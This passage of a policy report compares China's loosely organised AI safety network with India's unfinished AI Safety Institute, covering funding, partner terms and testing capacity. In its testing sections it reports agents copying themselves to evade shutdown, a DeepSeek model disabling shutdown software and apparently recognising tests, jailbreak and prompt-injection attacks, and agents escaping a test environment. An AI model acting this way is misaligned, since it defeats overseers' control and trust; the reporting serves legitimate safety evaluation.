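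A simpler explanation is that rival bodies would not give way and none was strong enough to take charge. Geopolitechs suspected that the association was loose because Chinese research institutions lacked unified leadership, and that the government either had not decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were. Elmgren and Guest had already raised the possibility of rivalry inside the party and state over the institute's location, staff and goals. Several agencies share responsibility for AI policy, including the Cyberspace Administration and the science and industry ministries, and each would have had reason to object to a national institute under another's control.

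Both accounts predict a network with many respected members, so the membership is not evidence for one over the other. The lack of a central office is more informative. A government that only wanted to avoid favouring one laboratory could still have given the association a neutral secretariat with its own budget. Its absence is easier to explain if the agencies could not agree on who would control it. But the government may have wanted little more than a Chinese presence in international discussions, which would hardly require a large staff. Singer and colleagues think official support came mainly from a desire to take part in these discussions.

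There is no direct public evidence that a ministry blocked a stronger institute, and no official has explained the network as a way to avoid choosing a winner. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews, however, and may have heard more than they could attribute. Both explanations could be true, because a government has most reason to avoid choosing when the losers would be powerful enough to resist. The evidence supports the "no winner" argument better as a description of the result than as an account of anyone's motives.

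Tsinghua comes closer to leading the association than any other member. It provides the contact address and many of the leading experts, and Yao also runs another of the eight institutions. In Provan and Kenis's terms, Tsinghua looks like an informal lead organisation, but there is no public sign that it has the powers of a formal one, such as assigning work to the Shanghai AI Laboratory or spending money on CAICT's behalf. With eight members, some of which compete with one another, the association is also at the upper end of the range in which Provan and Kenis thought shared control might work. If the government wanted the association to do more than hold meetings and issue joint statements, it would probably have to give Tsinghua or a new secretariat real authority over the other members, a decision the network has allowed it to put off.

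## India's institute: the hub, the partners and the terms between them

India's plan gives a government hub authority over its partners and money to pay part of their costs, which settles a question that China's association has put off. By late November 2026, however, there was no public sign that the hub had any partners, and officials still spoke of the institute as a future body.

### From the ministry down to the institute

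The institute's chain of command starts at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which set up a non-profit company, Digital India Corporation. A division of that company, IndiaAI, runs the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. The mission has seven pillars, most of which promote AI by paying for computing power, training, data or start-ups. The smallest pillar, Safe and Trusted AI, funds safety projects and houses the institute.

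Official documents describe this chain in slightly different ways. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, in December 2024, junior minister Jitin Prasada said that the division sat under Digital India Corporation. IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* places the division directly under the ministry. The difference probably matters little from day to day, since Abhishek Singh was both a senior MeitY official and chief executive of IndiaAI when the government announced the institute. Despite its full title, "Independent Business Division", the division is not independent of the government.

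The institute has no known legal form. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the original announcement, describes it as "incubated by IndiaAI Mission". This suggests that the institute might one day separate from the Mission, but the announcement does not explain how or when. Until then, Digital India Corporation or the ministry would presumably have to employ its staff and sign its agreements. A partner would at least know which part of the state it was dealing with, whereas a partner of CnAISDA can't be sure.

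### A fifth of one per cent

MeitY told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that it had allocated ₹20.46 crore (a crore is ten million) to Safe and Trusted AI, about 0.2 per cent of the mission's five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore. The allocation for computing power is more than 220 times as large, and even the one for overheads and contingencies is five times as large.

The pillar's allocation is worth roughly $2 million, less than Britain's institute receives every fortnight. Indian salaries are lower, so the money can pay for more staff, but it also has to fund the pillar's research projects.

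The allocation may be a poor guide to what the government wants to spend on the institute, because the cabinet approved the mission ten months before the institute was announced. The government could add money or draw on other parts of the mission, but there is no public sign that it has. The Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), published more than two years after the mission began, still lists the pillar's allocation as ₹20.46 crore.

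The mission has also spent much less than its announced total. According to the Financial Express, it spent ₹19.25 crore in the financial year that ended in March 2025, less than the safety pillar's allocation alone. For the following year, the government budgeted ₹2,000 crore and later cut the estimate to ₹800 crore. It then set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. A shortage of money for the mission as a whole is unlikely to explain the institute's delay.

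### Adviser or regulator?

Indian experts began seriously discussing a national institute in 2024. In June, a month after the AI Seoul Summit, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) compared foreign institutes and examined whether India needed one. MeitY then consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's framework, scope and way of working. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a New Delhi non-profit concerned with marginalised communities, made a written contribution, *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), dated 4 October.

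The Indian government had several foreign models to choose from. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* described Britain's institute as a start-up within government. The United States had put its own inside a standards agency and gathered more than 280 organisations into a consortium around it. India's eventual design is closer to the American one, with a small government centre and many outside participants. But India wants each partner to supply a staffed unit, whereas the American consortium's members mainly helped develop guidelines and standards.

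A view also emerged during the consultation year that the institute should have no regulatory powers, in line with the fears Chaudhuri had recorded. Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, raised the idea in Parliament in December, asking whether the government saw the institute as "an advisor and not a regulator". He also asked whether the government had settled a procedure for choosing the institute's members.

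Prasada's reply in the Rajya Sabha answered neither question. He described India's place in international AI rankings and progress under each of the mission's pillars, and said that a consultation had taken place. He also said the institute was meant to be "a key pillar in advancing AI governance", a phrase that could describe either an adviser or a regulator.

The best evidence that the institute will be an adviser is the mandate IndiaAI later published, which gives it no power to demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a product from going on sale. Britain's institute has no such powers either, but the British government said so from the beginning. India's government only left them out of the mandate, so a minister could add them later without withdrawing a public promise.

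Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, announced the institute at the end of January 2025. The same event also covered a supply of more than 18,000 AI processors and a call for proposals to build Indian AI models. According to IndiaAI, the institute's research would use Indian datasets and reflect the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. Research institutions, universities and private companies would join the hub and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

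### The call for partners

IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners on 9 May 2025. It gave them one month to apply and later extended the deadline to 9 July. In the call, IndiaAI gives the institute four tasks:

- to promote research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce risks from AI;
- to write frameworks, guidelines and best practices suited to India;
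- to run training and awareness programmes;
- to prepare India for the next generation of AI systems.

This mandate is broader and vaguer than that of Britain's institute, whose first function is to test advanced models. The Indian plan lists testing as one of several fields in which a partner may offer help, alongside legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, training and product development, so a partner could do everything the hub asks without examining a frontier model.

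IndiaAI let almost any kind of Indian organisation apply, including public and private universities, research institutes, government agencies, companies, start-ups and trusts. Each could submit only one proposal, but several could apply together if they made clear who would do what.

A successful applicant must then create a cell, a dedicated team that does the work the institute assigns. The cell's staff would belong to the partner, but IndiaAI describes the cells as the institute's "decentralised capacity". So the cells are supposed to be the institute's technical workforce, and the hub need not have its own laboratory.

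The hub decides what each cell does. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, it would consider five things:

1. the partner's expertise;
2. the areas in which the partner has offered to help;
3. its detailed proposal for each area;
4. the people it plans to put in the cell;
5. the institute's own work plan.

The first four depend on the partner, so applicants have considerable influence over their initial assignments, but the work plan gives the hub the final say. IndiaAI also expects each partner's work to be "dynamic" and to change as new needs arise. This flexibility makes sense in a fast-changing field, but a university might recruit a specialist in biased hiring software and find a year later that the hub wants tests of autonomous agents.

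IndiaAI planned to pay partners through grants-in-aid, which are public grants for a stated purpose with conditions attached. The hub can therefore offer money for specified work, which nobody in CnAISDA appears able to do. But the call doesn't specify who may publish a cell's findings. This would matter a great deal if a cell found a dangerous flaw in an Indian company's model, because the university might need the ministry's permission to publish the result.

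### Who can afford to be a spoke?

The conditions for partners were more demanding than the long list of eligible organisations suggests. On its web page, IndiaAI asks only for technical expertise, suitable infrastructure and a clean legal record, and refers applicants to separate guidelines for the details. The more specific terms below come from fundsforNGOs and Kumar's news article *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*.

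| Reported condition | Source |
|---|---|
| Indian citizens or people of Indian origin hold at least 51 per cent of the shares, and no foreign corporation is the parent company | fundsforNGOs |
| Educational institutions already have a laboratory, project staff and relevant publications | fundsforNGOs |
| An expert with over ten years of experience in AI leads the cell | Kumar |
| The cell has at least three technical staff, one of them stationed at MeitY in New Delhi | Kumar |
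| The partner pays at least half of the total project cost | Kumar |
| The partner may not spend mission money on hardware, and overheads and travel have limits | Kumar |

Kumar's article describes the rules imperfectly. It lists "legal and governance think tanks" among the eligible applicants, while the official page lists "legal entities under Indian law", a much wider category. The staffing and cost rules are specific enough that Kumar probably took them from the guidelines, but they are still one journalist's summary.

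The cost rule is likely to exclude the most applicants. A large public university can count the salaries of professors it already employs toward its half of the cost, if the rules allow this, and a big technology company can treat its half as a modest expense. A small non-profit that studies how AI affects poor communities usually relies on grants, so it would need a second donor before it could accept the first grant. Many start-ups would have the same difficulty.

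The mission could offer little in return. If the pillar's entire five-year allocation went to ten cells, each would receive about ₹4.1 million a year. With an equal contribution from the partner, each cell would have ₹8.2 million a year to cover its leader, at least three technical staff and all other expenses. The actual amount would be lower because the pillar already supports 13 research projects.

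The ban on buying hardware favours institutions that already own powerful computers, though the mission's subsidised processor rentals may make it less of an obstacle. By December 2025, according to the Financial Express, start-ups, universities and public bodies could rent them for ₹65 per processor per hour. Running eight processors non-stop for a week would therefore cost about ₹87,000. Renting also makes more sense than buying for a cell that runs large tests only occasionally. But the rule on existing laboratories excludes a new university group that has good researchers and no equipment.

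The experience rule favours senior academics. Anyone with more than ten years in AI by mid-2025 had entered the field by 2015, long before the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made chatbot safety a common research subject. Some of the best testers of today's models have too little experience to lead a cell. They could still join as technical staff, and an established professor may be better able to protect a small team from competing demands within a university.

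Each partner must send one person to New Delhi, which is up to a third of its minimum technical staff. For the hub, this could be the most useful term in the call. Ten partners would give it ten technical people who know what the cells can do and whether their work is sound. In Provan and Kenis's terms, this could turn a hub that only administers grants into one with enough expertise to lead. But the secondees would still depend on their home institutions for their careers and might hesitate to report that a colleague's work was poor.

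The ownership rule excludes the Indian subsidiaries of foreign companies such as Google and Microsoft, as well as start-ups in which foreign investors hold most of the shares. It prevents these foreign companies from helping to judge their own models, but it also keeps out many engineers who understand those models well. The published criteria do not similarly exclude Indian companies that build AI models. Kumar even presents it as an attraction that start-ups could help shape the rules they will later have to follow. A company might well pay half the cost of a cell for that influence, so the cost rule may attract the applicants with the strongest commercial interest in the results.

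Together, these terms best suit the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading public engineering universities, because they have laboratories, senior researchers and regular public funding. A network built mainly from them would be technically credible. But it might have little experience of how AI affects people who don't speak English or can't easily complain about an automated decision, even though the government has made India's social and linguistic diversity a central reason for the institute.

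### Still no named partners

There is no public list of the organisations that applied or of any that the hub accepted. Almost 15 months after the extended deadline, Rudra Chaudhuri wrote in the Hindustan Times that the institute had "drawn a range of proposals", but he named no partner (*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, 1 October 2026).

Being a partner is different from receiving a research grant. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, announced that IndiaAI had chosen five projects from more than 400 proposals. Those proposals answered a separate call from December 2024, and grant holders do not have to set up a cell or accept other work from the institute. The number of proposals suggests that many Indian organisations want to work on AI safety, so a lack of interest is an unlikely reason for the lack of public information about partners.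 The more demanding terms of the partnership call may have deterred some of them.

The hub may have selected partners privately and be waiting to announce them all at once. Or it may have decided not to sign agreements until the institute has a legal basis and a director, a post the ministry advertised in May 2026. The second explanation better fits what officials have since said about the institute's status.

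### Established, working or still to come?

The government has variously described the institute as finished, unfinished and under way. In January 2025, it announced that the institute "will be set up". Just over three months later, IndiaAI wrote in the partnership call that the institute "has been established".

Officials still described the institute this way around the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. In an interview reproduced in EdexLive's *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment*, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke of "the launch of the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025". In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the institute "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust".

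The language became more cautious in the summer. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), a news agency article on Prasada's written reply to the lower house on 29 July, reports that the institute was "being established" as a hub for Indian research. On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that the mission intended to support more safety projects once the institute was formally constituted. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) paraphrases rather than quotes this remark, but the paraphrase indicates that the institute had not yet been formally constituted.

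The later statements deserve more weight because they are more specific and because an official who runs the mission has little reason to understate its progress. They also fit the missing partners and the search for a director. The earlier claims were not necessarily dishonest, since "established" may have meant only that the government had approved the institute and given it a place in the mission. But readers could easily have concluded that a working institute existed, and some foreign surveys of AI safety institutes count it as one.

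The government could formally establish the institute in several ways. MeitY could issue an order creating it inside the ministry or IndiaAI, which would be quick but leave it dependent on them. The ministry could instead register a separate non-profit company or society with its own board. Parliament could also create the institute by law, which would take longest but best protect it against a later minister's change of mind.

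Chaudhuri wants something more ambitious than an office within MeitY. In the Hindustan Times, he warned against "one more administrative unit tucked inside a ministry". He compared the institute's importance to that of India's Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1948, and its space agency, founded in 1969. The comparison helps his case for a prominent scientific leader, but it is less useful as a guide to structure, because those two bodies built large technical organisations of their own, while the plan for the institute relies on cells at other institutions.

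### The institute's role in the 2025 guidelines

MeitY gave the unfinished institute an official role in its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025. The guidelines, which are not legally binding, divide responsibility among three national bodies. An AI Governance Group and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would provide strategic oversight, and the institute would handle "technical validation & safety research".

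Technical validation presumably means checking whether an AI system, or a tool for making one safer, works as its developer claims. The group could then decide whether a problem needed action by several ministries, and the committee could advise the group on the options. This separates testing from policy, much as Britain does, and keeps the institute out of enforcement decisions.

In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau presented all three as new institutions. Two now exist. Mint (2026) reported that MeitY had set up the first in April 2026 under a longer name, the AI Governance and Economic Group, and had also created the expert committee. According to Business Standard, the group coordinates AI policy across the main ministries, their departments and sector regulators.

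The ministry took about five months to set up the group after it was recommended, while the institute had still not been formally constituted 20 months after it was announced. The comparison is a little unfair, because an institute needs a director, staff, money and agreements with partners, and a committee of existing officials is much easier to set up. Still, India has a group to coordinate policy and a committee to advise it, but not the institution that was supposed to supply them with technical evidence.

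The expert committee can fill part of this gap by reading foreign test results and consulting Indian researchers. But it cannot easily find out whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Tamil or Bengali unless somebody tests it. For now, the government would have to ask a university, a company or the developer itself to run the test.

### A future law could change the institute's job

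On 8 October 2026, one day after Shrivastava's remarks, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. Business Standard reported him as saying that the paper would form the basis of new rules and that industry would have to do much of the work. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* treated the announcement as a change of direction, because the government had previously argued that existing laws and voluntary norms were enough.

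The paper was late. In early November, the Hindustan Times reported that the ministry was still drafting it and expected to ask who should regulate AI and how to decide who is responsible for harm. One official argued that banking and financial market regulators should lead in their own industries, because strict rules from MeitY would affect everyone. Under that approach, the institute could provide technical services to many regulators, so that none would need its own laboratory.

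Later that month, officials told NDTV (*AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*) that the paper was undergoing internal vetting. It would then go to other ministries and after that to the public, before the government began drafting a law. About a week earlier, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* had cited unnamed sources in reporting that a draft law was in its final stages. It also reported that the paper was expected as early as December, perhaps with 60 days for public comments, and that legislation was possible in parliament's budget session. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the slower timetable looks more likely after one missed deadline.

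NDTV also reported that the government was considering an AI safety institute that could develop testing and evaluation skills, 22 months after Vaishnaw had announced one. The officials may have been discussing a new statutory body, a stronger version of the existing plan or the same institute in loose terms. None of these readings suggests that the institute was already developing those skills.

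The most important proposal for the institute, reported in NDTV Profit's headline, is that AI models may have to pass tests before launch. Its sources said the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. If Parliament made such tests compulsory, someone would have to run them or check the developers' own results. An institute that did this would have considerable power over companies even if another authority signed the final decision, and the question Prasada avoided in 2024 would need an answer.

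The partnership terms would also need to change. Asking a university to pay half the cost of research it already wanted to do is reasonable, but asking it to subsidise a compulsory public inspection is much harder to justify. A cell inside an Indian AI company would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether a competitor's model was fit for release. The hub would need full funding for these inspections, rules against such conflicts and enough staff of its own to repeat a disputed test.

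## Can a distributed body test AI models?

Neither China nor India has a body that can receive a new model, assign it to the right laboratories and publish a single assessment. Some members of China's association already test models, but they work separately. India's hub has no known teams to direct, though it may one day have to run or check compulsory tests.

### What a tester needs

Testing capacity has six parts:

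- access to the model, ideally before release and with some safeguards switched off, so that testers can see what it is able to do as well as what it refuses to do;
- skilled staff who can design tests and tell a weak model from a badly run test;
- computing power to run the model many times;
- agreed methods, so that different teams can compare their results;
- independence from the developer;
- the right to publish, even when the findings embarrass a company or a ministry.

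Open-weight models make access easier. Li Xiaojian, who heads the Beijing model-testing company Fangcun AI, told Global Times that limited access to the inner workings of closed models can constrain outside researchers (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). But testers still need enough computing power to run an open model, and some have a trillion parameters. Outsiders also cannot download an open model before its release.

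### "The members can test, so the network can"

The best argument that CnAISDA can test AI models is that its members CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI already do. This argument holds only if somebody can direct the members, combine their results and obtain access on their behalf.

CnAISDA has no known power to direct anyone, so any of its laboratories could decline an urgent test because its researchers were busy. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the Indian testing company AiEnsured described a similar weakness in industry bodies. In Shinde (2026), *AI agents raise safety concerns*, he argued that an industry body without the authority to demand tests or delay a release is more of a "coordination forum". He proposed a regulator as the remedy, but even voluntary testing needs someone who can assign the work.

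Combining results is harder than collecting them. Two laboratories may test different versions of a model, allow it different numbers of attempts or disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer. If one reports a low risk and the other a high one, somebody has to find out whether the difference comes from the model or the testing method.

A developer will give model access only to a partner it can trust and hold to its promises. It will probably want a confidentiality agreement before sharing an unreleased model. If the association could not sign one and a member signed instead, only that member would have access.

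None of this matters much for research on models that are already public. Several laboratories that choose their own questions may even find more problems than one agency with a fixed programme. The argument from the members is therefore sound for research after release but weak for urgent testing before it.

### Shanghai's risk reports

The most detailed public evaluations by a CnAISDA member come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of risk. The researchers set a "red line" at outcomes they considered intolerable and a "yellow line" as an early warning. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards, and development or deployment of those in the red zone should stop.

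| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
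| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. If one had, the laboratory could have recommended a halt but had no evident power to impose one. The laboratory ran some of the tests with Inspect, free software from Britain's institute. AI Frontiers reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluations were moving closer to British and American ones. Methods can evidently spread between countries without a formal agreement.

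In February 2026, the laboratory published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, and revisits five of the seven areas. It leaves out biological and chemical risks, on which the first report had called for more detailed work.

Their cyber test had 32 challenges. In 17, an AI agent attacked one computer with a known weakness. Seven involved several computers, sometimes including secure ones, so the agent had to work out which to attack. Five required the agent to break into one system and use it to reach another. In the last three, a modern firewall protected the target. An agent had up to five attempts at each challenge, and the researchers combined the results into a score from 0 to 1.

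Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. Agents often failed when secure computers surrounded the vulnerable one, which suggests that tests with a single weak target overstate their abilities. No agent completed the longest chain of attacks.

The cyber results also contain contradictions. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but their table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333 on these challenges, or one success in three. They name ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B as the weakest model, with 0.075, although two others scored lower in the table. If the text about the firewalls is right, Claude's total should be about 0.27. It would still come first, but governments would want to know whether AI agents can defeat current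 defences. Another member could settle this by repeating the test, but nobody in the association seems responsible for requesting it.

The self-replication test used older models, all from the 2025 report. The researchers put an AI agent in charge of a service on a computer cluster and told it to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies. To succeed, the agent had to create a separate copy that this process would not touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 per cent of runs without its extended thinking mode and in 40 per cent with it, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in half. The test shows that the agents could copy themselves under pressure, but it is weak evidence that they would do so unprompted, because the researchers had told them to keep the service running.

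In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested agents that rewrite their own instructions after reading an online forum for AI agents. They attacked the agents with 30 hidden or deceptive commands before and after the changes. The attacks were slightly less successful afterward, perhaps because many forum posts were about security. The researchers tested only a few open models and left out the leading closed ones, citing "practical constraints", so access already limits what the laboratory can study.

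The update also became outdated quickly. It concluded that the risk of advanced autonomous cyberattacks remained low. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The laboratory had tested earlier models, so its result may have been right at the time. But a government that relies on such tests needs a team to repeat them for each new generation of models.

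### A rival benchmark in Beijing

Beijing-AISI, the municipal institute that the association left out, published its own large evaluation in the same month. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk. These covered basic harms such as hate speech and privacy violations, subjects such as robots, scientific research and loss of control, and risks in particular industries. The evaluation also used five methods of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

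The Claude models were the safest overall, and the DeepSeek and GPT families matched them or came close. Meta's Llama models refused many direct requests for harmful material, but jailbreaking made such requests succeed at least several times as often. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version on several measures. Nearly all models did well on basic harms but worse when acting as agents or on scientific and catastrophic risks.

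These results are hard to combine with Shanghai's. Tong and colleagues rank models against one another, so even the safest model in their ranking could be dangerous. The Shanghai zones are supposed to show whether a risk is acceptable, although the update reports mostly scores. The two groups also tested different sets of models. Tong and colleagues criticise earlier work, including the first Shanghai report, for paying too little attention to unforeseen threats and relying too much on existing data. The criticism may be fair, but it shows that the two laboratories are far from agreeing on methods.

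Less is known about the other two evaluators. Singer and colleagues write that CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory run checks ranging from whether a model produces content that China considers harmful to its image to whether it would help somebody make dangerous chemicals. They say the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. A network could help by asking each member to publish its methods in the same format.

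### Nothing under the association's name

There is no public sign that CnAISDA has published any evaluation under its own name. The Shanghai reports carry the laboratory's name, and *ForesightSafety Bench* carries those of Beijing-AISI, the Institute of Automation and several other organisations in Beijing. Yet CnAISDA presented both Zhou Bowen, who co-wrote the Shanghai update, and Zeng Yi, who co-wrote *ForesightSafety Bench*, as leaders on its website.

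The association therefore already connects the people it would need for a joint evaluation. Each of the two studies has 21 authors, though some may have contributed only briefly. For a joint project, both groups could run the same test on the same model and explain any differences in their results. This would cost little and need no new law, but somebody would have to choose the test and persuade both groups to accept a result that might embarrass one of them.

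### Members that also build models

Because the Shanghai laboratory develops its own models, a poor result for a competitor could help its products. Its researchers may also design tests around the safety methods they know best. There is no evidence that they have skewed a result. Neither report lists any of the laboratory's own models among those selected for evaluation, so it has not publicly evaluated them alongside its rivals' models. But this also means readers can't tell from these reports whether its models are safer.

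The conflict of interest extends beyond Zhou's laboratory, which tested one of Z.AI's GLM models. Z.AI describes itself as a product of technology transfer from Tsinghua University, the organisational centre of the association. A network can address such conflicts by having a member with no interest in the product test it, which a single agency that built models could not do. But the association would need a rule on who must stand aside and somebody to enforce it.

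Independence can also limit a tester's access. Fangcun, whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model in October 2026. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek and used the same public interface as any customer. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown.

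This is useful to businesses that use the model, but Fangcun published it after the release. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. Closer access to the model might have helped the testers investigate this.

### Compulsory checks and voluntary promises

The Cyberspace Administration, which is not a member of the association, oversees China's compulsory safety assessments. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China.

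The American research firm SemiAnalysis argues that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* explains that the rules do not require developers to assess or publish the risks that arise from a model's capabilities. A chatbot might therefore satisfy the regulator even if no one has checked whether it could help carry out a cyberattack.

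China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers such dangers but is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the second version, from September 2025, as an "instruction manual" with more than 30 measures for developers, providers and users. China's national computer emergency response centre coordinated the drafting under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. CnAISDA's members could help turn the framework into tests, but the regulator would decide whether a company had to take them.

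The seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 commitments promised more than the law requires. According to AI Frontiers, the commitments closely mirror those that developers around the world made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. But the article reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the signatories gave CnAISDA a right to test their models.

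Chinese AI companies have rarely published safety test results. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had results by the day of release. It gave no comparable figures for American companies. The Chinese companies may have run more tests privately. Many of the models predate the commitments, so these figures do not measure compliance. Even so, outsiders could seldom check whether a Chinese developer had tested a model before release.

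In November 2026, Z.AI staff and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. A framework written with the developer may suit the company's needs better than one imposed from outside, but someone independent still has to check whether the company follows it.

### India's 13 projects

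India funded research on safety tools before creating the institute that might use them. The government chose eight of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar's 13 projects in 2024 and the other five in 2025.

The first eight projects cover machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), synthetic data, bias, explanations of AI decisions, privacy, ethical certification, algorithm audits and governance testing. Three of the later five aim to detect deepfakes or forgeries, including fake voices. Another examines gender bias in language models that advise farmers. The last, Anvil, is a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models and other generative AI. It is the closest of these projects to the work of Britain's red team.

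Most of these projects should produce tools or methods that other people can use. A reliable detector of cloned voices, for example, could help the police and banks even if India never tests a frontier model. But a testing service also needs somebody to choose the models, run the tools on each new version and report the results to the public or the government.

IndiaAI's 2025 call for a stress-testing tool was a step towards such a service. A stress test examines how an AI system behaves in difficult conditions, such as a cyberattack, a natural disaster or a sudden rise in traffic. Applicants had to address at least two of four areas:

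| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data and model behaviour | Mixed languages, noisy images, attempts to manipulate the model |
| Systems and operations | Heavy traffic, failed connections, limited power |
| Safety and fairness | Harmful answers, worse performance for smaller language groups |
| Security and privacy | Leaks of personal data, theft of the model |

IndiaAI wanted working tools and excluded academic concept notes and one-off benchmarks that others could not reuse. This was sensible, because a reusable tool can keep up with new models better than a fixed list of questions. The mixed-language requirement suits India particularly well, because many people there switch between Hindi and English within a sentence, and a safeguard that works in one language may fail when the two are mixed.

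Each project could receive at most ₹1 crore, roughly $100,000, for one year. IndiaAI would not supply computing power or pay for servers or laptops, so applicants had to use machines they already owned or find computing elsewhere. This funding might be enough to build a tool for testing small systems, but not to run thousands of long tests on the most capable open models.

The terms were clearer about publication than those for the institute's partners. The guidelines let researchers publish without asking permission for each paper, provided they acknowledged IndiaAI, sent it a copy and first took care to protect any patentable results. But researchers needed IndiaAI's approval to collaborate with foreigners, and IndiaAI reserved the right to take over a project's intellectual property without compensation in the interest of "Indian sovereignty". If cells worked on similar terms, they could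 publish fairly freely but could not be sure of keeping control of their tools.

### Does India lack a tester and a benchmark?

In October 2026, Rudra Chaudhuri wrote in the Hindustan Times that no Indian body, public or private, is dedicated solely to testing models released to Indian users and publishing independent assessments. A week later, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, said in Ayush's article that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark".

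Chaudhuri's claim is narrow and looks right. Indian universities and companies test AI systems, but only as one of many activities. The institute itself can't be a counterexample because it has not yet been formally constituted.

Vatsa's claim is too broad if measuring bias counts as safety work, as the IndiaAI Mission assumes. In 2024, researchers from IIT Bombay and other institutions published IndiBias, a benchmark for measuring social bias in language models in the Indian context. It covers English and Hindi and includes caste, which foreign benchmarks usually neglect. If safety work covers only dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control, IndiBias does not refute his claim.

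Vatsa also said that models are not tested on benchmarks developed independently in India, which is a more serious problem than the number of benchmarks. A university that publishes a good dataset cannot make a foreign company test a model on it. Chaudhuri noted that India-first benchmarks were in preparation and that a benchmark's usefulness depends on the institution able to test against it. The hub could be more useful to India as a permanent user of existing tests than as a sponsor of new ones.

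### Thirty testers in eleven places

If India's hub had ten partners and each supplied the reported minimum of three technical staff, it would have 30 testers. Ten would work at the ministry in New Delhi and the other 20 would stay at their home institutions, two in each. The ten experienced cell leaders would bring the total to 40 if the three-person minimum does not include them.

Britain's institute reports more than 100 technical staff. India would need 34 cells of the minimum size to pass 100. Building larger cells would be easier than managing 34 partners, but each partner would have to pay half the cost.

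The distribution of the staff matters as much as their number. Four British experts worked together on the anthrax test. An Indian cell of the minimum size would have only two technical people at its own site, so it would need help to assemble such a team. The ten staff in New Delhi could form one themselves, and they might end up doing India's testing while the cells supplied specialists in languages, medicine or cybersecurity. India would then have, in practice, a small agency with outside experts, although its official documents describe a network.

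These ten technical staff would also need a computing budget and permission to spend most of their time on tests. If the ministry asked them to write guidelines, answer parliamentary questions and supervise grants, they could have too little time left to test models.

### Institutes that have tested together

The best evidence that separate organisations can test models together comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have different governments, budgets and languages, and no institute can give orders to another. Yet they had completed three joint exercises by the summer of 2025.

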